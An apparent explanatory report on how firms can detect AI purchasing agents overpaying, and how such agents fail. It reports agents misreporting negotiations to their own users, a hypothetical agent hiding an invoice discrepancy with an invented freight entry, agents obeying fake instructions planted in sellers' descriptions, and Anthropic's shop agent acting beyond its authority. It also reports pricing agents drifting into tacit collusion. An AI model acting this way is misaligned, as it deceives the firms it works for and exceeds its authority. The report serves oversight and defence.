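An AI reviewer can also trust another AI too much. Lijo had a model check briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures from company filings. When the drafter's error rate was high enough to justify checking and he told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he understated that rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model with explicit instructions about costs, so other reviewers may behave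 differently. Still, a firm could weaken the check without anyone noticing by telling its reviewing AI that "our purchasing agent is highly reliable".

Anthropic says that the classifier cannot replace careful human review of high-stakes changes. The wholesaler could sensibly have a second AI read all 10,000 orders and have the manager use the original bids to judge the largest 400, with planted errors to test them both.

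## Can a firm tell when its AI agent gets a worse deal?

A manager can catch a wrong quantity by comparing the order with the warehouse's request. A price that is 2% too high is much harder to catch, because she would have to know what price someone else could have got, and for a single deal she usually can't. A firm that makes thousands of similar deals can find out by experiment whether it is overpaying, but it can't tell from its ordinary records.

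### Why a bad price raises no alarm

A supplier complains within days if a payment fails, but has no reason to complain about an overpayment. The higher price is probably within budget too, since most departments base this year's budget on what they paid last year.

To measure the loss, the firm would need to know the counterfactual price, meaning the price another negotiator, human or AI, would have got on the same deal. Nobody sees this price, so firms use substitutes such as the supplier's first offer. Suppose another negotiator would have got steel tube for $100 a length. The supplier opens at $110 and the agent settles at $104. The agent has saved 5.5% on the first offer but overpaid by 4%. A vendor reporting on its own agent will naturally mention the saving, and even Walmart's reported savings were not measured against a counterfactual price.

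Firms can also see how often an agent reaches agreement, but that rate is a poor guide to price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), AI models ran a simulated online business and bargained with suppliers whose lowest acceptable prices the researchers knew. Every model reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The prices they got differed more. On a scale where accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50 and bargaining down to the supplier's cost would have scored 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60.

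A high agreement rate can be a bad sign, because an agent can close more deals by conceding more. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that, in simulated sales, general-purpose models that closed more deals typically captured less of the available gain.

The agent's account of a negotiation may also be wrong. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations, some with a user whom the agent could consult. In about 13% of the runs with an active user, the agent misreported the talks to that user, for example by saying the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting had almost no correlation with the agent's results, so a good price is little evidence of an honest report. The users were themselves AI models,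 and another model judged the transcripts, so the rates with human users may differ. Still, a firm should calculate savings from the supplier's messages and the signed contract, not from the agent's summary.

Those messages can also reveal one cause of bad prices. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses fixed code to check an agent's log for breaches of its duties to its principal, and estimates how much the principal loses when the agent discloses the worst price it would accept. The wholesaler could search its own logs for messages in which the agent told a supplier the budget, and could recognize these as mistakes without knowing what price it would otherwise have got.

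### Project Deal

The most direct evidence that people overlook a worse deal comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude models trade their personal belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

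Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market was real, and all its agents used Opus. Employees exchanged the goods after those agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparisons between Opus and Haiku therefore rely on simulated deals, though participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey.

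Anthropic estimated from all 782 deals in the four markets that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each gap was 12–13% of the mean. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Both average effects were statistically significant, but Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

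Participants hardly noticed when their agent got them a worse deal. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. In the survey, they also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A firm would find it even harder to compare, because it sees only one result.

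However, the rankings are weak evidence. With only 28 participants, the true share who would prefer their Opus results could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A participant might also reasonably prefer the market where she overpaid by $3 but got a better lamp.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they traded small personal goods in a market that the company didn't make especially competitive or adversarial. A professional buyer knows the price of steel better than most people know the price of a used snowboard, and would probably notice a 12% overcharge. But a firm's agent has to deal with suppliers who want to exploit it, and simulations such as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also suggest that weaker agents cost their users money.

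Participants also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Those instructions had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave them.

### Missing money in online advertising

Firms have traded with each other for years in another automated market, programmatic advertising, where software buys ad space on websites one ad at a time. The advertiser's money passes through an agency, a buying platform and a selling platform before it reaches the publisher. For a long time, even very large advertisers didn't know where their money went.

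ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace the spending of 15 of them, including Unilever, Shell and Tesco. According to ISBA (2020), publishers received 51% of the money and identifiable fees accounted for another 34%. PwC could not attribute the remaining 15%. In individual supply chains, the unattributed share ranged from 0% to 86%.

This doesn't prove that anyone overcharged the advertisers. ISBA lists innocent explanations, including currency conversion, fees outside the data and occasional estimates. The 15% figure also covers only 12% of the ads in the study, because the buyers' and sellers' records for the rest were too poor to match. In PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?*, Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, calls problems with data access and quality the real story. Even though the advertisers and publishers cooperated,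 PwC needed more than a year to get the records, and one data set could require permission from four companies.

According to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*, the unattributed share had fallen to 3% in a second study by ISBA and PwC in 2023, partly because the auditors had better access to logs of individual ad sales. Digiday also reported that independent researchers still considered the market far from fully transparent.

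But a firm can trace all its money and still get a bad deal. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, studied $123 million of spending by 21 marketers in 2022 and 2023. Of every dollar that entered a buying platform, only 36 cents effectively reached consumers. Transaction costs took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went on ads that people could not see, that bots viewed, that nobody could measure, or that appeared on websites built mainly to carry ads. These websites took about 15% of spending, and Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown* reports that advertisers had bought space on them unknowingly.

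By the third quarter of 2026, these websites' share had fallen to 0.4% in the ANA's regular benchmark, which covered 102 marketers. Auditing succeeded here because advertisers could avoid the sites once they knew about them. Yet only 43.1% of spending met all the benchmark's quality criteria, and advertisers could not measure the quality of another 19.1%. The later sample includes much more television advertising, so its overall figures can't be compared closely with those from 2023.

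Advertisers who looked only at price could also misjudge their deals. In Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which covers the second quarter, the weaker-performing advertisers paid $6.55 per thousand ads and the stronger ones paid $7.90. Per thousand ads that met the quality criteria, the weaker group paid $13.80 and the stronger group $11.94. In the third quarter, the weaker group still paid less after the same adjustment, but the gap narrowed from $2.37 to $1.06. An agent told to lower prices could make the same mistake for a wholesaler by accepting slower delivery or a shorter warranty.

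Quality is easier to check in most purchasing than in advertising, because a wholesaler can weigh and inspect its steel, while an ad disappears within seconds. Records may be no easier to get, however, because an outside vendor often runs the agent and keeps the logs. In mid-2025, only 21 of the 39 participants in the ANA's benchmark had full access to logs of individual ad sales. In IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), 36% of surveyed video ad buyers wanted an audit trail for AI agents. A firm that wants to check its agent's bargaining should put the right to complete negotiation logs in its contract with the vendor.

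### How many deals it takes to detect a 2% overcharge

A firm that spends $50 million a year through an agent that pays 2% too much loses about $1 million a year. But prices also vary with volume, season, delivery date and supplier. If the prices of comparable deals have a standard deviation of 15%, about two thirds of them fall within 15% of the average. An agent that overpays by 2% would then pay more than the usual average on 55% of its deals instead of 50%, a difference nobody would notice by reading the orders one by one.

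The firm can compare the agent's average price with the average from a second group of deals that someone else negotiated. The number of deals it needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of prices and δ is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ at 15% and δ at 2%, the firm needs about 880 deals in each group, or 1,760 in total.

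| Deals in each group | Smallest overcharge the test would reliably detect | Yearly cost of that overcharge on $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.4% | $4.2 million |
| 100 | 5.9% | $3.0 million |
| 200 | 4.2% | $2.1 million |
| 880 | 2.0% | $1.0 million |
| 3,530 | 1.0% | $0.5 million |

A firm with only 200 deals a year could put 100 in each group, but a real 2% overcharge would then produce a significant result only about 16% of the time. A manager who saw no significant difference might conclude that the agent bargains well, even though the test was too small to show that. Combining several years of deals would help if the vendor hasn't changed the model during that time.

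### Random holdouts

The most reliable test is a random holdout, in which the firm sends a randomly chosen share of its deals to another negotiator and compares the prices. If buyers instead choose which deals to keep for themselves, they may keep the difficult ones, and the agent will look better than it is.

Holdouts suit tail spend, where deals are small, similar and numerous. The wholesaler's agent places 9,600 unread orders a year, so 1,760 orders would take a little over two months. The cost depends on who negotiates the other half. If a human buyer's time costs $1,500 per negotiation, 880 negotiations would cost $1.3 million, more than the $1 million the firm would lose in a year from a 2% overcharge on $50 million. Using a second vendor's agent at $150 per negotiation would cost $132,000, but it would show only which agent is better, and both may overpay.

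Repeated orders from the same supplier also provide less information than the formula assumes. If 40 suppliers each set one price for all their orders, the firm has closer to 40 independent observations than 880. It should then assign all of a supplier's orders to the same group, and it will need many more orders.

The agent must also be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. Pan and colleagues found that parties with an active user got payouts 13.7% higher, on average, than those whose agents worked alone from written instructions. Users who gave guidance only at the start produced about half that gain, and those who just replied "I'll leave it to you" produced none. A firm that tests an agent with an experienced buyer advising it may therefore overestimate what the agent will achieve alone. The overestimate could be small for contracts with many terms, because most of the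 gain came from simple games about one sum of money, and there was no significant gain in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods.

### Parallel negotiations

A firm needs far fewer deals to detect a difference in price if two agents negotiate the same purchase, because the goods and circumstances, which cause most of the variation in price, are then the same for both. If these shared factors account for 90% of the variation, about 90 purchases are enough to detect a 2% difference, instead of 1,760. Anthropic made a similar comparison in Project Deal, using 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average.

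A wholesaler can't repeat a negotiation the way Anthropic could rerun its market, because the supplier will remember the first one. If two agents of the same buyer contact a supplier, it will probably recognise the goods and quote both the same price. It might also resent spending time on a negotiation that the buyer never meant to complete. *Paying to Know* (2026) makes a related point about research on shopping agents: nobody can run such experiments on real buyers cheaply or ethically.

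For standard goods, the firm can avoid this by sending the agents to different qualified suppliers, telling the suppliers that they are competing, and buying from the cheaper one. It should assign the agents to suppliers at random, so that one agent doesn't always get the cheaper supplier. This brings back some of the variation that the shared purchase removed, so the firm will need more than 90 purchases. The method doesn't work for a custom part that only one supplier makes.

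The firm can also let both agents bargain with a simulated supplier. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) lets firms enter a catalogue of their products with a reference price and the highest and lowest past prices for each. The simulated supplier's limits are then known, so the test software can measure how close each agent came to them. This is a good way to reject a weak agent before it can commit any money. The test doesn't show what a real supplier would have accepted, and the past prices may include overpayments.

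### Outside price benchmarks

An outside benchmark, such as a published index of steel prices, is the cheapest method and needs the fewest deals. The index already accounts for changes in the market. If the firm's prices normally vary around the index with a standard deviation of 5%, the firm can detect a 2% overcharge with about 50 deals. But if the index is 2% too low for the firm's grade of steel or terms of delivery, the result will look the same as an overcharge.

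Benchmarks can also measure the wrong thing. Trustworthy Accountability Group's *TAG/ANA/ Fiducia Analysis Quantifies Level of "AI Slop"* (2026) found that websites full of mass-produced AI text scored better than ordinary websites on the advertising industry's standard quality measures. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand ads on these websites and $6.15 elsewhere, after adjustment for those measures. An advertiser that relied on the measures would have mistaken the worse websites for the better ones.

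Comparing an agent's prices with the prices other firms paid is also less reliable if those firms use the same AI model. If the model concedes too early in every negotiation, all the firms will overpay, and each agent's prices will look normal against the average. A benchmark that includes deals by human buyers, or by agents on different models, is less likely to hide the overpayment.

None of these methods works well for a large contract that a firm signs once every five years for a part that only one supplier makes. The firm can ask an engineer to estimate what the part costs to produce, which would expose a price that is 40% too high. But an estimate that could be off by 10% cannot reveal a 2% overcharge. On a $20 million contract, that overcharge is $400,000, and the firm will probably never know whether it paid the extra money.

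## How AI agents fail when they can commit a firm's money

A firm that can't tell whether its agent overpaid on one contract can still learn what kinds of mistakes agents make and block the ones it can. Researchers have had agents bargain in simulated markets, run a small shop with real customers and close a company's books. The failures fall into eight kinds, some of which a firm would discover within days and others perhaps never.

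| Failure | Example at the wholesaler | How the firm might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated limit | Agrees to $104 a length when told to pay at most $100 | Software compares the price with the instruction |
| Revealing the budget | Tells a supplier that $2 million is available | Someone searches the agent's messages |
| Settling early | Accepts the first price that fits the budget | Only by comparing many deals |
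| Bargaining without end | Still haggles when the steel runs out | The warehouse complains |
| Taking the first offer | Buys before two cheaper bids arrive | Someone reads the late bids |
| Falling for manipulation | Believes a false claim that a competing supplier has closed | Someone checks the claim |
| Misreading terms | Overlooks that the price excludes freight | The freight bill arrives |
| Hiding a discrepancy | Books an unexplained $400 as freight so that an invoice matches | An auditor goes back to the documents |

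Many of the measurements come from simulations with models that the leading labs have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now. But small models often did worst in these tests, and vendors have a reason to use them, because an agent that handles thousands of small purchases has to be cheap to run.

### Broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* had nine language models bargain over consumer products. Each model acted as both buyer and seller, and bargained with every model, including itself. The experiments used 50 products from a collection of 100, which ranged from electronics to cars and houses. A language model estimated what each product had cost the seller. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below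 the seller's cost, and instructions to refuse any deal it could not afford.

AI buyers exceeded their budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. Sellers were told never to sell below cost but did so in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

These rates are probably higher than most firms would see, because two of the five budgets left the seller no profit, and a sensible agent would usually have declined to make a deal. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. But a purchasing manager who gives an agent an unrealistically low target creates the same conditions as the experiment's tightest budgets.

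Exceeding a budget is the easiest failure to prevent, since a hard limit can block any order above it. The limit also has to cover the agent's messages. If the agent has already accepted an over-budget price by writing "we accept $104" to the supplier, blocking the purchase order leaves the firm in a dispute about whether it has a contract.

### Leaked budgets

A hard limit does not stop an agent from revealing how much it can spend. In the same experiment, buyers had instructions not to disclose their budget unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Sellers then based their price on that figure. When the budget was above the retail price, some buyers paid more than retail, although the more capable models avoided this.

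AI sales agents are also bad at protecting confidential information. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on simulated sales and customer service work. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for such work. Some requests were for information the agent should have withheld, such as another customer's orders or the company's unpublished pricing strategy. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests.

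That result partly reflects the models' instructions, which didn't say which prices were secret. But when the researchers added explicit confidentiality rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro still refused only 24% of the requests in single exchanges, and its score on legitimate customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-4o-mini refused the most, 63%, but it did poorly on the legitimate tasks with or without the rules.

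The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such rules better. A firm can avoid depending on that by keeping the secret from the agent. The wholesaler could store its true maximum of $108 a length in separate software and tell its agent only to aim for $100. If the supplier refuses to go below $103, the agent has to ask permission, which takes time but reveals nothing to the supplier.

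### Settling early or not at all

An AI buyer's budget can influence the price it pays even if it never reveals that budget to the seller. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only close a deal at a discount. The tendency still matters to a firm that bases this year's budget on last year's spending, because an agent that stops bargaining once the price is within budget will pay last year's price even if the market has fallen.

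Other agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the software ended the talks after 30 rounds. This happened most often with weak buyer agents on low budgets. The extra rounds use little computing, but a wholesaler could run out of steel while its agent haggles. A deadline after which a person takes over solves most of the problem, and the firm will notice if the deadline doesn't work.

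The researchers also estimated what a weaker model costs its user, using 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison had completed. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, three weaker buyers paid 1–2% more and three weaker sellers received 7–14% less.

The paper describes the sellers' loss as lower profit, but the percentages refer to the sale price, so the effect on profit would be much larger. A seller with costs of $80 who gets $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of its revenue and 70% of its profit. However, the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items, presumably houses, and are a poor guide to losses on cheap items such as screws.

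A firm that mainly monitors its buying agent may be watching the wrong one. Against the same weak opponent, switching the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while switching the buyer's model changed it by 2.6. If the same holds for steel, the wholesaler has more to lose from the agent that quotes prices to its customers than from the one that buys for it.

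### The first offer to arrive

The previous experiment had one buyer and one seller. A firm can usually choose among several suppliers, which should protect it from a bad price as long as its agent compares them.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested AI agents in a simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, received proposals and paid. A purchase succeeded only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and a lower price earned a better score. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, the better models came close to the best possible result.

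Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Agents chose it 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most tests. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first proposal won 4.5 times as often as the third. Some agents never waited for a second proposal.

More choice also made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. The researchers suspect that agents given a longer list talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive first. This weakens the argument that an agent helps a firm because it can consider far more suppliers than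 a person can.

Taking the first acceptable option does little harm when an agent is choosing a restaurant. On the $2 million steel order, the same habit would cost the wholesaler $60,000 if the best of five quotes were 3% below the first. The habit would also be hard to spot, because the wholesaler's records would show requests to five suppliers and a purchase from one, just as they would after a competitive process.

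Purchasing departments solved this problem long ago with sealed bids. Ordinary software can hold all the quotes until a deadline and then give them to the agent together. It should also shuffle them, because one small model in the experiment, Qwen3-4B, chose the third of three identical businesses 57–67% of the time. Larger models showed little position bias.

### Manipulation by the other side

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by putting false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text that posed as instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

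These tricks were crude and fixed, but a human counterpart tries another when one fails. Anthropic found this out when it let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff could message Claudius to request products and haggle, and many tried to take advantage of it.

In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, sold them at a loss, and let staff talk it into discounts and free items. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius did not take up the offer and only promised to keep the request in mind.

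Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per item than a discount does. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

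Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, this could be a serious weakness in purchasing. When a supplier explains that her costs have gone up, the agent may treat her like a user with a problem and spend the wholesaler's money to help her.

Anthropic's staff were unusually motivated to trick the shop, and they knew a lot about how such models work. An established steel supplier would probably not invent an award, because it has a relationship to protect. But it will bargain hard, and since it deals with the same agent every month, it can learn over time which tactics work on it.

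### Misread terms

Agents are better at following a fixed procedure than at judging whether a deal complies with the rules. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83% of the workflow tasks in business-to-business sales. On tasks such as checking whether the products in a quote broke company policy, the best model scored 43%.

Results were worse when the agent had to ask for information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score in business-to-business work fell from 54% to 35% when a simulated user revealed the details gradually over a conversation. In nine of the 20 failures that the researchers read, the agent had not gathered everything it needed. If a quote did not mention freight, an agent like this might assume that the price included it, whereas a human buyer would have asked.

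Terms can be illegal or beyond an agent's authority even if the agent reads them correctly. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, an engineer proposed a contract to fix the January price of onions. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

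Onion futures are an unusual case, and many human buyers would not know the law on them either. But a human buyer is more likely than an agent to notice that a kind of contract is unfamiliar and ask a lawyer. A firm can require legal review by letting the agent accept only types of contract that a lawyer has already approved.

### Hidden discrepancies

An agent told to finish a task can sometimes do so by inventing whatever is missing. For a time, the first version of Claudius told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. In the simulated negotiations by Pan and colleagues, agents misreported the talks to their own users in about 13% of runs.

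The equivalent in accounting is an entry that exists only to make the totals agree. Suppose an invoice is $400 higher than the order, and the agent has to clear all invoices by Friday. If it can create entries as well as match them, it can record the $400 as freight to make the documents agree. No one seems to have published data on how often agents do this with real invoices. The danger is greatest where the firm judges the agent by the number of invoices it clears, because each hidden discrepancy then counts in the agent's favor.

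Firms can protect themselves with an old control, separation of duties. An agent that matches invoices should not be able to change the records it compares, and it should have an easy way to report that it could not finish.

### Ten steps at 99%

A purchase requires many correct steps in a row. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

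0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About one order in ten therefore contains at least one mistake, or roughly 960 of the wholesaler's 10,000 orders a year. With 50 steps, only 61% of orders would be free of mistakes. To get all ten steps right in 99% of orders, the agent needs to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. If a check after every step catches and corrects half of the errors, the share of orders free of mistakes rises from 90% to 95%.

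Errors are rarely independent. If the same confusing orders cause most of the errors, the share of orders without errors could be as high as 99%. But an early error, such as a misread quantity, can spoil the whole order even if the agent carries out every later step perfectly.

Bookkeeping errors can carry forward, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's. In 2025 the research company Penrose tested whether leading models could close the books of a real software business, using a year of its financial data. Small errors compounded over the year (Lee, *AI In Accounting*). Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* treated the result as evidence that language models could not do accounting accurately. An agent that misbooks $10,000 a month and never corrects it will be $120,000 out by December, even though its error rate has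 not changed.

*Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the British accountants' professional body ICAEW, similarly points out that 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong, and that those ten could be critical because the errors are essentially random. For the wholesaler, truly random errors would be fairly mild. Only 400 of its orders a year are between $40,000 and $80,000, so ten random errors a year would hit one of those less than once every two years. It would be worse if errors clustered on unusual orders, which are often the large ones.

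### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on some of this work. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests models on tasks such as classifying transactions, reconciling bank accounts and processing invoices. *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the best model in March 2026 scored 77.3% on 101 tasks. On the current leaderboard in *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from DualEntry, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lead at 91.1%. If the tasks are the same, the best model's failures fell from about 23 to 9 in roughly half a year. A vendor runs the test, and developers may have trained newer models on similar questions, but an improvement this large is probably at least partly real.

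Longer tasks remain much harder. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks at ten simulated companies, each at the end of a month. Claude Fable 5 met the most of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt, at 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.5%. Mercor stresses how rarely any model succeeds consistently. Consistency matters more to a firm than the average score, because an agent that closes the books correctly only in some months needs checking every month.

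More than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved the tasks, and Mercor (2026) classified why the models failed. Faulty reasoning accounted for 19 of Claude Fable 5's 24 failures and 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 28. In other cases, the models did not find information or follow instructions. Giving an agent better access to a firm's documents will therefore not be enough to prevent these failures. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5%, but that score is based on 100 tasks, so it does not show how much models have improved since the first results.

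Better models reduce crude failures, such as selling below cost or accepting an invented award as real. In Anthropic's shop, loss-making weeks became rare in the second phase. But the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer models. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and research prices and delivery times before it made an offer. A wholesaler could get some of the same benefit without waiting for a better model.

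Some AI agents still settle early in negotiations. In the 2026 simulation E-Commerce Bench, Kimi K2.6 bargained suppliers down only a little from their first quotes. Greater capability also does not ensure that an agent does only what its principal has authorised. For example, an agent with permission only to collect quotes might cancel an existing order to free up the budget for a better one, which a less capable agent might never have thought to do.

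### Documented losses between firms

No court ruling, regulator's notice or company report seems to document a case in which an AI agent lost a named firm a known sum in a deal with another firm. Anthropic's shop comes closest, because it lost real money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. But the customers were Anthropic's staff, and the supplier was Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment.

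The lack of cases is some reassurance that agents don't often make very large mistakes. If they often ordered ten times too much steel, a few of the resulting disputes would probably have reached a court by now. It is much weaker evidence that small losses are rare. Few firms let agents commit money without approval, and those that do have little reason to publish their mistakes. The details of Knight's and Citigroup's losses became public largely because regulators investigated them, and no regulator routinely examines how a wholesaler buys steel.

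Most of the failures in this evidence would not lead to a dispute, because the buyer receives what it ordered at a price it agreed to. Firms could be losing 2% on thousands of such deals without anyone documenting a case.

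## Do errors spread from one firm to its trading partners?

A wholesaler that pays 2% too much for steel mainly harms itself, since its supplier gains what it loses. But if its AI agent orders ten times the steel it needs, the supplier may buy raw material and hire an extra shift before anyone notices, and both firms lose money. Errors can also spread when two firms' agents react to each other, when each firm in a supply chain overreacts to the orders it receives, or when many firms use the same AI model. The evidence for the first two is fairly good, though most of it comes from simulations. The case for the third rests mainly on warnings from financial regulators.

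### A book for $23.7 million

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book. Used copies cost $35, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Both sellers apparently let software set their prices. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that one seller, profnath, charged 0.9983 times its rival's price to be slightly cheaper, while the rival, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it.

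Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% per round:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that starts at $100 takes about 52 rounds to reach $23.7 million, since 1.268⁵² is roughly 230,000. The starting price hardly matters, because starting at $35 adds only four or five rounds. A smaller mark-up would have slowed the spiral, but prices would still have risen with any mark-up above 0.17%.

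The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. In an extract in Using Data's *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*, Eisen remarked that the algorithms had no built-in sanity check. For a spiral that began at $100, a hard limit of $500 would have stopped the increases in the seventh round.

Probably nobody bought the book at these prices, so the two sellers lost little more than a sale. A similar loop could cost firms more if they have already agreed to trade. Suppose two steel distributors buy from each other when they run short, and each has a contract that sets its price as a percentage of the other's list price. Their agents could then keep increasing the prices on the invoices without either firm deciding to charge more.

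### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing agents can also settle at a high price, which is harder to notice than a book priced at $23 million. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which simple learning programs reached such prices by trial and error.

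Undercutting a rival brings a quick gain, but it may start a price war. Suppose a seller would earn an extra $4,000 this week by cutting its price, then $2,000 less in every later week because its rival responds. Two weeks of losses would cancel the gain, so a seller that plans further ahead does better by keeping its price high. An agent told to maximise long-term profit can reach this conclusion even if nobody at the firm has thought about collusion.

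Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using DeepSeek-R1 agents that repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but did not know how demand worked. The researchers varied how far ahead the agents had to plan, how much they knew about rivals' past prices, and how many agents competed.

| Sellers in the simulation | Price above the competitive level |
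|---|---|
| Two short-term planners | about 0% |
| Two long-term planners | 22% |
| Three long-term planners | 36% |
| Four long-term planners | 11% |
| Five long-term planners | 3% |
| One long-term and one short-term planner | 10% |
| Two sellers, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| One language model and one trial-and-error program | 2–8% |
| Two long-term planners, one on a smaller model | 21% |

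If the wholesaler spent $50 million a year on steel at prices 22% above the competitive level, it would overpay by about $9 million. If it had five competing suppliers and prices were 3% above that level, it would overpay by about $1.5 million. A published steel index would not reveal either overpayment, because the index would include the raised prices.

These simulated sellers set prices in an open market, but a steel supplier often quotes privately and may never learn what its rivals offered. That should make tacit collusion harder, as the result with unequal data suggests. Keppo and colleagues also found that telling agents to avoid collusion affected their behaviour, so a supplier that doesn't want its agent to collude can tell it not to.

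### Hospitals' AI and insurers' AI

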